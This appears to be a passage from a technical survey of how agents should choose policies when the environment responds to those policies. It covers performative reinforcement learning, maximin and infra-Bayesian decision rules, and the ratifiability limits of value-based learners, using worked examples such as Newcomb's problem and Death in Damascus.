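The weights show how much each situation matters to each other one. Suppose a bank decides whether to lend to an agent by predicting two things: the probability r that the agent would repay a loan, and the probability s that it would go to a loan shark if refused. The bank lends with probability

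0.3 + 0.6r − 0.2s.

The signed influence on the bank's decision is +0.6 for the situation "has the loan" and −0.2 for "was refused". The influence measure drops the signs, giving 0.6 and 0.2. Whenever there are two actions and two observations, the influence measure m_b(b′) is how much switching the action at history b′ changes the probability of the next observation at history b.

In a strong locally affine environment of this kind, the influences on any one observation add up to at most 1. Consider two policies, one that chooses the action that raises the observation's probability wherever the agent has influence, and one that chooses the action that lowers it. The probabilities under these policies differ by the sum of the influences (here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8), and two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. This rules out one kind of trap, an environment that punishes any deviation from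 a prescribed policy, however small and wherever it occurs.

Affine probabilities do not make the policy value affine. Suppose a loan is worth 10 to the agent, repaying costs 6, and a refusal is worth 0. The policy value is

V = (0.3 + 0.6r − 0.2s)(10 − 6r).

The agent bears the cost of repayment only if it gets the loan, so V includes a product of two probabilities and therefore an r² term. With s = 0, V is 3 if the agent never repays, 3.6 if it always does, and about 4.2 at the optimum, r = 0.58. The situations also interact, since raising s lowers V at a rate of 2 if the agent never repays but only 0.8 if it always does. The Surprise Game has the same structure because the agent loses only if it fights and the monster is ready, which happens with probability p².

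The agent therefore can't optimise each situation separately. In *UDT1.01*, Diffractor proposes that it estimate its current policy, work out which actions would raise V if taken slightly more often, shift the policy towards them, and repeat. He also describes a cruder rule that needs no random numbers. The agent predicts its own policy, works out once which action would raise V if taken slightly more often, and takes that action. In the Surprise Game, it fights if it thinks its probability of fighting is below 1/4, and plays safe if it thinks the probability is higher. If its beliefs about itself are accurate, they have to settle near 1/4. This works only if the monster can't predict each choice better than the agent can, since otherwise the monster would be ready for every fight.

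### Outgrowing early commitments

An agent that maximises V sometimes acts against its interests in its current situation. For example, it repays the loan because the bank's forecast of repayment made the loan more likely. This is sensible when the policy really has such influence, but an inexperienced agent may wrongly believe that it does. If the agent chooses its whole policy at the outset, it could be stuck with its early mistakes permanently.

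Influence measures make this worry precise. Let μ(b′) be the probability of reaching situation b′ under some baseline. The ordinary consequences of an action in b′ have a weight of roughly μ(b′), and its influence on the first observation has a weight of m(b′). If a situation has probability 0.001 and influence 0.03, the influence counts about 30 times as much as the ordinary consequences. If the probability is 0.5 instead, the ordinary consequences matter far more.

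The test in *UDT1.01* extends the comparison to influence on any earlier history b. For every infinite history h, with h_i its first i observations, the average of the ratio

m_b(h_i) / μ(h_i)

over the first n steps must approach zero as n grows. Every step at which the influence on b outweighs the ordinary consequences adds at least 1 to the sum, so the share of such steps also approaches zero. The agent then spends a vanishing share of its time deferring to its early self.

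Strong local affineness nearly ensures this. The agent reaches situation b′ with probability μ(b′), which then adds m_b(b′)/μ(b′) to the sum. The μ cancels, so the expected sum is the total influence on b, which is at most 1. So on average, the agent defers to any one earlier history at most once. But the test applies to every history, not just on average. On a history the agent considered very improbable, μ is tiny, and the agent might go on deferring indefinitely.

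### From nearly stationary to nearly optimal

The results so far leave open whether a climb ends anywhere good. Chen and Huang give an answer for performative reinforcement learning, in which every policy has its own Markov decision process. They look for a stationary policy, from which no small change raises V to first order. Every optimal policy is stationary, but a stable one may not be. In an example from Mandal and colleagues, an agent chooses action a with probability θ, and the rewards are 1/2 − cθ for a and 1/2 + cθ for b, where c is a small positive constant. Always choosing b is stable. But the value per round is

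V(θ) = 1/2 + c(θ − 2θ²),

which rises from θ = 0 and peaks at θ = 1/4. Apart from its scale, this is the curve of the Surprise Game.

Chen and Huang assume that rewards and transition probabilities have finite sensitivity to the policy, and that their slopes change smoothly with it. They also assume that the agent spends at least a fraction D of its discounted time in each state, whichever policy it follows. They add an entropy bonus with weight λ to the reward, so that the agent gains by randomising.

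Under these assumptions they prove that, for any two policies,

V(π₁) ≤ V(π₀) + G(π₀)/D − (κ/2)·|π₁ − π₀|².

Here V includes the bonus, and G(π₀) is the largest first-order gain available from π₀. The margin κ grows with the weight of the bonus and shrinks as the environment becomes more responsive. If κ is at least zero, the last term can't raise the right-hand side, so a policy whose first-order gain is at most Dε is within ε of the best policy.

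The proof follows a path between the two policies. In a fixed environment, for any mixture of the shares of time that two policies spend on each state and action, some third policy produces exactly that mixture. Total reward is linear along this path, and the entropy bonus makes the value curve downwards. When the environment depends on the policy, the mixture is no longer exact, and Chen and Huang bound the error in terms of the environment's sensitivity and smoothness. As long as the bonus outweighs the error, V is concave along the path. If π₁ is better than π₀, V must therefore rise as the path leaves π₀, so the agent would notice that a small step towards π₁ is an improvement.

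The required bonus can be very large. For the Surprise Game, the formula requires λ to be at least 4, even if future rewards count for almost nothing. The bonus for tossing a fair coin is then about 2.8 per round, in a game where no reward exceeds 1. The best policy under this objective is p = 0.47, which is worth 0.513 in the original game and is much closer to the stable policy than to the optimum. Without the bonus, V in this game is already concave and an agent could climb straight to p = 1/4, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Where κ is negative, it guarantees only that the shortfall is at most ε plus |κ| times the number of states, which is about 4 here when the bonus is negligible.

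### The algorithm and its cost

Performative gradient descent needs a known objective and a known family of distributions. Chen and Huang's algorithm uses only estimates of each policy's value. In every iteration the agent takes three steps:

1. It picks N random directions in which to change the policy, and for each direction it deploys one policy slightly to either side of the current one.
2. It estimates the slope of V from the differences in value.
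3. In each state, it finds the action with the steepest slope and moves part of the way towards a policy that nearly always takes that action.

The agent keeps every action's probability at or above a fixed floor, because the slope of the entropy bonus becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero. Chen and Huang show that every stationary policy gives each action a probability above this floor, so the floor doesn't rule out any of them.

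In the Surprise Game without a bonus, an agent at p = 0.4 could deploy p = 0.35 and p = 0.45. Their average rewards are 0.5525 and 0.5225, so the slope is −0.03/0.1 = −0.3, which is exactly 0.5 − 2p at p = 0.4. The agent finds this slope without seeing the monster or separating the two terms. But rewards vary from round to round, so it needs about 2,000 rounds at each policy to reduce the typical error in its slope estimate to 0.1.

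The algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ policy evaluations, apart from a logarithmic factor, to come within ε of the optimum. Each evaluation requires a deployment, because the environment has to react to the policy. For ε = 0.1 that is 10,000 deployments, ignoring constants that grow with the numbers of states and actions. Each evaluation must also be accurate to about ε². If the agent evaluates a policy by averaging independent runs, that takes about 1/ε⁴ runs per policy, or 100 million in total for ε = 0.1. That is a lot of runs, but the exponent doesn't rise with the number of parameters, whereas the exponent for a grid does. In Chen and Huang's one simulated environment, the algorithm found better policies than retraining did, whether or not the score included the bonus.

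*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates the slope from its parts. It adds two terms to the usual formula for reinforcement learning, one for how the policy changes the rewards and one for how it changes the transition probabilities. In a simulated grid world, this method reached an average return of about 18 after 1,000 iterations, while two retraining methods stayed near 0. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker. Even for the family of environments the paper analyses most closely, the guarantee allows the policy's value to fall short of the best by as much as R/(1 − γ), where R is the largest possible reward and γ the discount factor. Any policy's value lies between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ), so the guarantee rules out at most the lower half of that range.

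### Where local search stops short

Following the full slope does avoid some of the failures of retraining. In the example by Miller and colleagues where retraining converges to the worst policy, θ = 0, the full slope points away from 0 everywhere else, so a climbing agent ends at one of the two optimal policies. (At exactly θ = 0 the slope is zero, and the agent has to take a step at random.)

Improving the policy in small steps does not help when V has several peaks. In the earlier coordination game, where matching on a is worth 2 and matching on b is worth 1, an agent that chooses a with probability x has value V(x) = 2x² + (1 − x)², with slope 6x − 2. An agent that starts above x = 1/3 climbs to "always a", worth 2, while one that starts below 1/3 climbs to "always b", worth 1. From "always b", the only better policies choose a more than two-thirds of the time, and small steps never reach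 them.

The same thing happens within a single policy when several situations have to change together. *UDT1.01* likens the situations to players who share one payoff but can't coordinate. For example, an agent that chooses b in two situations might earn 2 only by choosing a in both, while changing just one choice lowers its payoff. Diffractor hopes that local optima will be less of a problem when policies have very many dimensions, because the climb then stops only at a point that is a peak in every direction. That may be true in many environments, but not in all. If the agent gains only by switching to a in a thousand situations at once, "always b" is still a peak in every direction.

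Mandal found a related gap for stability. In a small version of his example, an agent must survive two stages. One of two actions is safe and the other is fatal, and the same action is safe in both stages. The environment has two versions, which differ in which action is safe, and the agent always faces the version that is worse for the policy it deploys. An agent that mixes policies very close to 50–50 can face each version half the time, and survives with probability about 1/4. On that pool of environments, changing its behaviour in one stage gains nothing, but choosing the same action in both stages would raise its chance of survival to 1/2. A first-order check would therefore wrongly classify the mixture as stable.

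Small steps can also fail where the payoff is flat or the environment jumps. In the construction by Bollini and colleagues, the leader earns 0 everywhere outside one tiny triangle, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show which way to move. Where the environment jumps at a threshold, its sensitivity to the policy is infinite and none of the guarantees above apply.

No refinement of the method can remove these limits in general. Performative reinforcement learning covers stochastic games, which are Markov decision processes with several players, and Mandal and colleagues cite an earlier result that computing a leader's optimal commitment in these games is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find the optimal policy in all of them, even if the follower's response to every policy is known exactly.

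## Fifth view: pick the policy with the best guaranteed result

The first four approaches let the agent learn from policies that turn out badly. On the fifth view, an agent that can't count on learning this way should pick the policy with the highest guaranteed value across all the environments it hasn't ruled out.

One reason for this is that the agent may get very few experiments. A government that changes the eligibility rules for a benefit, for example, may get only one attempt. In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023) studied classifiers that get only one attempt, when people can change their features at some cost. They proved that for many kinds of cost, even a small error in the estimated cost can make the classifier practically useless in the worst case. They therefore computed, before deployment, the classifier with the lowest worst-case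 loss over a set of possible costs.

The other reason is that the true environment may not be among the agent's hypotheses. Vanessa Kosoy explained why in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. An agent has to compute with all its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent, and none can exactly describe an environment that contains the agent or others who can predict it. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a version with two players. Each assumes that the other uses some strategy from a set H, but a strategy that does well against everything in H may not belong to H. If so, at least one player faces an opponent that fits none of its hypotheses.

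### Maximin choice in the Surprise Game

Let M be the set of distribution maps that the agent can't rule out, and V_D(π) the value of policy π if D is the true map. The maximin policy is the π that maximises

min over D in M of V_D(π).

Suppose the monster's readiness in the Surprise Game is q = min(1, bp), and the agent knows only that b lies between 1 and 2. A readier monster never helps the agent, so b = 2 is the worst case for every policy. When b = 2, a policy p ≤ 1/2 is worth 0.5 + 0.5p − 2p², which peaks at p = 1/8. The table compares p = 1/8 with two other policies, one that is optimal if b = 1 and one that is optimal on average if all values of b are equally likely.

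| Policy | Value if b = 1 | Value if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1/4 (assumes b = 1) | 0.5625 | 0.500 |
| p = 1/6 (averages over b) | 0.556 | 0.528 |
| p = 1/8 (maximin) | 0.547 | 0.531 |

The maximin agent is guaranteed at least 0.531 and gives up 0.016 if b turns out to be 1. If b is 2, the agent that assumes b = 1 does no better than an agent that never fights.

Maximin ranks policies by their guaranteed value, not by their largest possible shortfall from the optimum. An agent that minimised that shortfall would choose p = 0.177, whose value is at most 0.0054 below the optimum for every b in the range. This policy's guaranteed value is 0.526, slightly lower than maximin's.

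### A safety margin around an estimated map

An agent with an estimated map can protect itself against errors in the estimate. In *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, Xue and Sun (2024) take M to be all maps that, for every policy, give a distribution within a radius ρ of the estimated one. They measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. If the true map is in M, the chosen policy's loss can't exceed its calculated worst case.

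In one of their examples, the policy is a number θ, the loss is θz, and z is normally distributed. Let z have mean 1 + θ and standard deviation 1 under the estimated map. The expected loss is then θ + θ², which is lowest at θ = −0.5. With ρ = 0.125, the worst map in M adds 0.5|θ| to the expected loss, so the robust choice is θ = −0.25. Its expected loss is 0.0625 higher than that of θ = −0.5 if the estimated map is right, and 0.0625 lower if the worst map is right.

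Their simulations show a similar trade-off. In one, the agent had credit records with nine features but had measured how applicants responded for only two of them. It assumed the other seven did not respond. When this was true, the ordinary optimum did better than the robust policy, but when the seven could respond moderately or strongly, the robust policy had the lower worst-case loss.

The radius is hard to choose, since a small one may leave out the true map and a large one makes the agent overcautious. Xue and Sun suggest listing the maps to protect against and taking the smallest radius that covers them at the chosen policy. No radius covers a map that produces outcomes with zero probability under the estimate, because the divergence is infinite. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) uses the earth mover's distance instead, which doesn't have this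 problem. Its algorithms are robust versions of retraining, so they search for a stable policy. The paper also bounds how far that policy can be from the optimal one.

### An error that more data cannot remove

A safety margin doesn't tell the agent which map is true. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, worked out what this ignorance costs an agent that has data only from before its first deployment. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard definition of learnability from samples.) The agent picks a classifier h that answers yes or no for each case x. Let P(x) be the probability that the true answer is yes before deployment. After deployment, this probability becomes

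- a₁P(x) + a₂ if h answers yes,
- a₃P(x) + a₄ if h answers no.

If the agent knows the four constants, it can estimate from the old data how often any classifier would be wrong after deployment. Kirev and colleagues proved that, in that case, every class of classifiers that is learnable in the ordinary sense remains learnable.

Suppose the agent knows only an interval for each constant, and the widths of the intervals add up to ε. An agent that uses the midpoints comes within ε of the lowest possible error rate, apart from a term that vanishes as data accumulate. No method can guarantee much better, because for any learning algorithm there is a case where its error rate is at least ε/4 above the minimum with probability at least 1/2, however much data it has. If ε = 0.2, this gap of ε/4 is five percentage points.

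For example, suppose half of all cases are "yes", and the agent must answer yes to everything or no to everything. Answering no changes nothing, so the agent is wrong half the time. Answering yes changes the share of "yes" cases to 0.25 + a₂, where a₂ is between 0.2 and 0.3, so the agent is wrong between 45% and 55% of the time. The old data are the same for every a₂, so whichever answer the agent picks, the other may be better by five percentage points, or half of ε.

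The maximin agent answers "no" because its error rate is then certain to be 50%. This limits how badly it can do, but it may still do worse than the best policy would. The error persists because the agent has no data from after a deployment, not because it has too little data. A single long deployment of "yes" would reveal a₂.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism extends maximin choice to agents that learn over time. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy proposed it in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) for agents whose hypotheses don't include the true environment. It changes ordinary Bayesian reasoning in three ways.

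First, a hypothesis assigns each policy a set of distributions instead of a single distribution, so it can be true without being complete. For example, it may specify only that the monster is ready at most 30% of the time. The agent can put probabilities on some possibilities but doesn't need them for all. Uncertainty without probabilities is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight.

Second, the agent values a policy by its lower expectation, which is its lowest expected return across the distributions in the set. Kosoy illustrates this in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) with Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. If the agent knows only that 40% to 60% of the balls are red, a bet that pays $100 on red is worth $40, and so is the same bet on black. If the agent instead assigned any single probability to red, the values of the two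 bets would add up to $100.

Third, the agent keeps track of what it would have earned if its observations had been different. Each member of the set consists of a distribution μ, a weight λ and a constant c, and it values a return f at

λ · E_μ[f] + c.

At the start, λ is 1 and c is 0. When an observation rules out some outcomes, the agent removes them from the distribution and adds to c what they would have contributed. It then rescales the whole set if necessary.

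An example shows what the constant does. An urn holds 10 red balls and 20 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions, and one ball is drawn. If it is yellow, the agent wins 1. If not, the agent is told so, bets on red or black, and wins 1 if it is right. An agent that plans to bet on black wins with probability exactly 2/3, because it wins if any of the 20 black or yellow balls is drawn. An agent that plans to bet on red is guaranteed only a 1/3 chance of winning, because there may be no yellow balls.

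Suppose the ball isn't yellow. If the agent dropped the yellow balls and rescaled each distribution, the probability of red would be between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of black between 0 and 2/3. Red would have the better worst case, so the agent would abandon its plan. With the constant, it sticks to the plan. If the share of black balls is x, the yellow branch contributes 2/3 − x, so betting on black is worth x + (2/3 − x) = 2/3 for every x, while betting on red may be worth as little as 1/3.

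This kind of consistency helps when a predictor responds to the agent's whole policy.

### What the experiments found

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, for small problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. As a check, they gave the agent a set with only one member, and it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent in four two-armed bandits.

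In Aryal and colleagues' first test of Knightian uncertainty, one arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change every round, and an adversary may choose them. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It can lose at most 0.3 per round compared with the better arm, whereas an agent that always pulls the first arm can lose 0.5. But the Bayesian agents in this comparison were each certain of one extreme case, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

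Their version of Newcomb's problem has $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. With a predictor of accuracy α, always one-boxing earns $10α on average and always two-boxing earns $(11 − 10α), so one-boxing is better if α is above 0.55. The agent chose the better policy at every accuracy tested. But it knew the payoffs, the accuracy and the predictor's rule from the start. Any agent that calculates the value of each whole policy would have done the same, so the result doesn't show whether an agent could discover the rule by experimenting.

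A third task, the "trap bandit", shows what an agent can lose by being cautious. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the arm with the 0.7 probability also occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. The agent can switch arms afterwards, so choosing it is not an irreversible mistake. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which arm is which, but not to whether the world is risky. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that either maximised expected reward ("greedy") or used Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random from the agent's beliefs and acts on it.

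| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, expects 1% | 595.2 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson sampling, expects 1% | 1.6 | 1.5% |

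When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with the wrong prior. When only one world in a hundred was risky, the agent gave up nearly all the available gain to avoid that risk. Its median regret was 39.6, about a hundred times that of the greedy Bayesian. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls.

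### Does the caution wear off?

The usual objection to maximin is that it is too cautious. Almost any policy could conceivably lead to disaster, and an agent that guards against every such possibility may never do anything useful. Defenders reply that the agent guards only against possibilities it can't rule out, and that fewer of these remain as it gathers evidence.

This happens in the Surprise Game with b between 1 and 2. Suppose b is really 1. An agent that deploys p = 1/8 finds the monster ready 12.5% of the time, and after 700 rounds its estimate of b has a typical error of 0.1. If it then rules out values of b above 1.2, the maximin policy rises to p = 0.208, which is worth 0.561, almost the optimum.

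The reply fails if the cautious policy is uninformative. Suppose the agent knows no upper limit for b. Then the monster might always be ready for any policy that sometimes fights, so the maximin policy is never to fight. An agent that never fights finds the monster unready whatever b is, so it never rules out any value of b and earns 0.5 forever. The same thing happens in the yes-or-no example above, where always answering no reveals nothing about a₂.

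Kosoy's remedy is to separate what the agent can learn from what it can't. Her example is a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights every day. The average number of leisure trips is constant but unknown. The split between the beach and the cinema is unpredictable, and may change abruptly with the timing of the lights. Each hypothesis specifies the average number of trips and allows any split. The city can learn that average from experience, and needs to guard only against the worst split.

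The agent is then pessimistic within each hypothesis but optimistic about which one is true, like the algorithm of Jagadeesan and colleagues for location families. It computes each policy's guaranteed value under each hypothesis that still fits its data, and deploys the policy with the highest such value. In the Surprise Game without an upper limit on b, this agent treats each b ≥ 1 as a hypothesis and starts with p = 1/4, the best policy for b = 1. If b is 4, the monster is always ready and the agent earns only 0.375, but it learns that b is at least 4.

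*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) develops a general theory of this approach, in which a single decision can be a whole policy. It measures regret against the best value that the true hypothesis guarantees. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and an agent with low regret for all of them earns at least about as much as the most favourable true one guarantees. Such an agent can therefore still exploit an easy environment. If "readiness is at most 2p" and "readiness is at most p" are both true, it earns about 0.5625 per round in the long run rather than just 0.531.

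Appel and Kosoy use a simulated betting market to decide which hypotheses to drop. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who bets against the market's forecast when it falls outside the set of distributions that the hypothesis allows. If the hypothesis is true and the forecast keeps falling outside that set, the bettor steadily makes money. But the market sets its forecasts so that total wealth never changes, which limits how long a bettor can keep making money this way. The forecasts must therefore come close to satisfying every true hypothesis, and the agent can discard hypotheses that the forecasts violate too often.

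In decision processes with a finite number of states and actions, this gives regret of order √T over T episodes, but Appel and Kosoy don't provide an efficient algorithm. Kosoy and Pathak found one for a special case, where the policies and the outcomes each form a ball and unknown linear equations link each policy to its possible average outcomes. Its regret is also of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate. Their agent starts with a very small set of responses to guard against and deploys the policy with the best worst case among them. It adds a new response when the observed average doesn't fit. It may never learn about some responses the environment could make, but this does no harm if the environment never makes them.

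The problem becomes NP-hard with small changes to this special case, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent). In most of these cases, even finding the maximin policy for a known hypothesis is hard.

Low regret also means less here than in the earlier sections, because the benchmark is a guaranteed value, not the value of the optimal policy in the actual environment. Within a hypothesis, the agent may stay cautious indefinitely. In the bandit with changing probabilities, for instance, the infra-Bayesian agent keeps pulling the second arm even if the first has given higher rewards for a thousand rounds. This is sensible if an adversary may be setting the probabilities, but wasteful if they are constant. Optimism about hypotheses also requires the agent to risk some bad deployments, which it can't safely do if it has only one attempt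 or if a mistake may be irreversible.

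## Does trying an action show what a policy of taking it would bring?

Deploying a whole policy can be slow and expensive, so an agent may prefer to experiment with single actions. It keeps its usual policy, occasionally takes a different action at random, and compares the rewards. Many reinforcement learners explore this way. Under a common rule called ε-greedy, the agent takes a random alternative with a small probability ε, such as 0.01, and otherwise takes the action that looks best. This works in an ordinary Markov decision process because the reward for an action doesn't depend on how often the agent takes it. But it can give the wrong answer in a policy-dependent environment, however long the agent experiments.

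*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of someone applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is a superb judge of character, or can read the applicant's source code, and wants a guard who wouldn't steal even when theft seems safe. Suppose the applicant steals only as a rare, random experiment. The interviewer may not foresee the theft, or may see no point in punishing a one-off anomaly, so the experiment goes well for the applicant. But if the applicant concludes that stealing is a good policy, they will look untrustworthy and won't get the job.

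V(π, π′) is the expected score of policy π in the environment that π′ brings about. An agent that follows π and only rarely takes action a instead learns roughly V(a, π), the value of a while others still respond to π. To judge a policy of always taking a, it needs V(a, a), the value of a when others respond to that policy.

In the Surprise Game, an agent that fights 2% of the time finds the monster ready in only 2% of its fights. Its average reward from fighting is therefore 0.98, while it gets 0.5 from playing safe, so it concludes that it should always fight. The monster is then always ready, and the agent gets 0. More trials would not have helped, because 0.98 is the correct average reward from fighting for an agent that fights 2% of the time.

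### Why value learners converge only to ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues worked out where such learning leads. They studied value-based agents, which keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s, and favour actions with high estimates. In Q-learning, the best-known method, the agent updates its estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)).

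Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The agent doesn't keep separate estimates for each policy, so it can't record that an action yields 0.98 under one policy and 0 under another.

Most of the results assume that the Newcomblike decision process is continuous, meaning that a small change in the policy changes the rewards and transition probabilities only slightly. An optimal policy then always exists, but a value-based agent may be unable to settle on it. To state which policies it can settle on, Bell and colleagues define two kinds of ratifiability:

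- Strong ratifiability is ratifiability as defined earlier: the policy takes only actions that are best given that policy.
- A policy is weakly ratifiable if all the actions it takes have the same expected reward, given that policy. Actions it never takes may be better.

Their central theorem covers agents that eventually take only the actions they estimate to be best, and whose estimates become accurate if the policy converges. If such an agent's policy converges, the resulting policy is strongly ratifiable in the states the agent visits infinitely often. Suppose the agent settled on a policy that sometimes takes an inferior action. Its estimates would approach the true values under that policy, so the better action would get a higher estimate and the agent would stop taking the inferior one. Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA meet the accuracy condition in continuous processes if the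 agent keeps its estimates in a table, uses suitable learning rates, and tries every action infinitely often.

In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is strongly ratifiable, so a value-based agent that keeps exploring can't converge to one-boxing, even though one-boxing is worth twice as much. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational decision must be ratifiable, but for these agents ratifiability results from how they learn.

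If the agent eventually stops trying some actions, the theorem guarantees only weak ratifiability. Every deterministic policy is weakly ratifiable, including one-boxing. An agent might therefore keep one-boxing because it has stopped trying two-boxing, but it might keep following a bad policy for the same reason.

Some optimal policies are not even weakly ratifiable. Bell and colleagues give an example with two actions, where the agent takes a₁ with probability p. Action a₁ gives a reward of 1 − 100(p − 1/2)², and a₂ gives 1 less. The optimal policy is p = 0.505, which is worth about 0.5. But a₁ is better than a₂ under every policy, so the only strongly ratifiable policy is to always take a₁, which is worth −24.

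Learning from actions does better when the optimal policy is ratifiable. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the agent's policy, some value-based agents learn to choose each action a third of the time, which is optimal. Bell and colleagues also expect most real environments to depend on the policy only in part; for instance, most of what surrounds a self-driving car responds only to its actions. They therefore think a practical approach is to extend value-based methods to detect and correct these failures.

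An agent's beliefs about itself can also make an optimal policy ratifiable. Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an action by its causal effects. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) considers CDT agents that can't tell whether they are real or a simulation run by the predictor. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing gains 5 if the agent is real, while one-boxing gains 10 if the agent is the simulation, because its choice then determines the prediction. An agent that considers both equally likely should one-box. This approach doesn't work in every game if the agent applies the environment's response directly to its simulated policy. In one counterexample, the optimal policy becomes ratifiable only after a further mathematical transformation.

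### When learning never settles

Every continuous Newcomblike decision process has a strongly ratifiable policy, but a learner may be unable to reach one. In Death in Damascus, the only such policy is to choose each city half the time, and an ε-greedy agent never does this. With ε = 0.01, the agent goes to one of the cities 99% of the time, and Death is usually there. The agent earns about 0.2 per round, while the optimal policy earns 5.

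A softmax agent can mix more evenly. It takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where β is a "temperature" that falls over time. At a high temperature the agent chooses almost at random, and at a low one it nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate.

Bell and colleagues tested softmax agents in an asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, where meeting Death in Aleppo pays 5 instead of 0. The optimal policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, which is also the only strongly ratifiable policy. After n steps the temperature was n^(−α), so a larger α meant faster cooling. They ran 20,000 simulations for each of many values of α, and 510,000 for each of the values between 0.5 and 0.55 that they examined most closely. A run counted as successful if the agent's estimate of Aleppo's payoff was at least 5.5 after 5,000 steps. Aleppo pays an average of 6.67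 under the optimal policy, but only 5 if the agent always goes there. The agents converged reliably if they cooled slowly enough, and the success rate plotted against α had a distinct kink at α = 0.5.

Slow cooling doesn't always help. Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem, which has three actions arranged in a cycle. If π_i is the probability of action i, its expected reward is

π_{i+1} + 4 · 13³ · π_i · (π₁ − 1/4)(π₂ − 1/4)(π₃ − 1/4),

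where the second term applies only if all three probabilities are at least 1/4. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to take each action a third of the time. Near this policy, the second term makes an action more rewarding as the agent takes it more often, by about 5 per unit of probability. An agent that happens to favour one action slightly therefore learns to favour it more. Bell and colleagues proved that a softmax agent almost surely never converges here if it tries every action infinitely often, uses the same learning rate for all actions, and lets its temperature fall to zero.

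They also suspect, but have not proved, that softmax agents fail to converge in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. The opponent chooses each action with the same probability as the agent. In five simulated runs, an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.01 kept switching between actions, in cycles that grew longer over time.

Failing to converge is an advantage in this game. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose all three actions equally often, and its value of −3 is the lowest of any policy. Always choosing the same action is optimal and leads to a draw every time. An agent that chooses one action 99% of the time and each of the others 0.5% of the time loses only about 0.09 per round, even if it occasionally changes its favourite action.

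The share of time an agent spends on each action may converge even when its policy doesn't. Bell and colleagues proved that, for ε-greedy agents whose exploration gradually fades in single-state environments, if two actions both have a positive long-run share, always taking one must be as good as always taking the other. In the Surprise Game, always fighting is worth 0 and always playing safe is worth 0.5, so only one of the two actions can keep a positive share.

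The agent can't settle on fighting, because if it always fought, it would get more reward whenever it tried playing safe. So if the shares converge and the agent keeps testing both actions, it ends up playing safe nearly all the time. Its occasional fights succeed and raise its average reward for fighting above 0.5. It then switches to fighting and starts losing, which brings the average back below 0.5. If its estimates are averages of all past rewards, both actions yield about 0.5 in the long run, so the agent does no better than it would at the stable policy. It never discovers that fighting with probability p = 1/4 would yield an average reward of 0.5625.

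An agent can avoid these problems by assigning values to whole policies, as on the second view. Bell and colleagues note that earlier researchers usually found that such agents converge to the best policy they consider. They also mention that an agent could learn a function that predicts any policy's expected reward, but it was unclear in 2021 how practical this would be. Aryal and colleagues cite the result on ratifiability as a reason to evaluate policies directly, as their infra-Bayesian agent does.

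### Letting others foresee the experiment

If the problem is that nobody foresees the agent's trials, the agent could make them predictable. The online post *Predictable Exploration* develops this idea. The agent still varies its actions, but follows a pseudorandom sequence that others can easily predict. In Newcomb's problem, the agent then finds a full box and gets 10 when it tries one-boxing, but finds an empty box and gets 5 when it tries two-boxing, so it learns to one-box.

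This approach falls short in the Surprise Game because the monster is ready for every predictable fight. Fighting therefore yields 0 and safety yields 0.5, so the agent learns never to fight and again misses p = 1/4. In a comment on the post, its author acknowledges that trying actions predictably can find good deterministic policies but gives no information about good random ones.

Predictable trials also do badly in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the other player foresees that the agent will cooperate, that player does best to defect, so the agent learns that cooperation yields 0.

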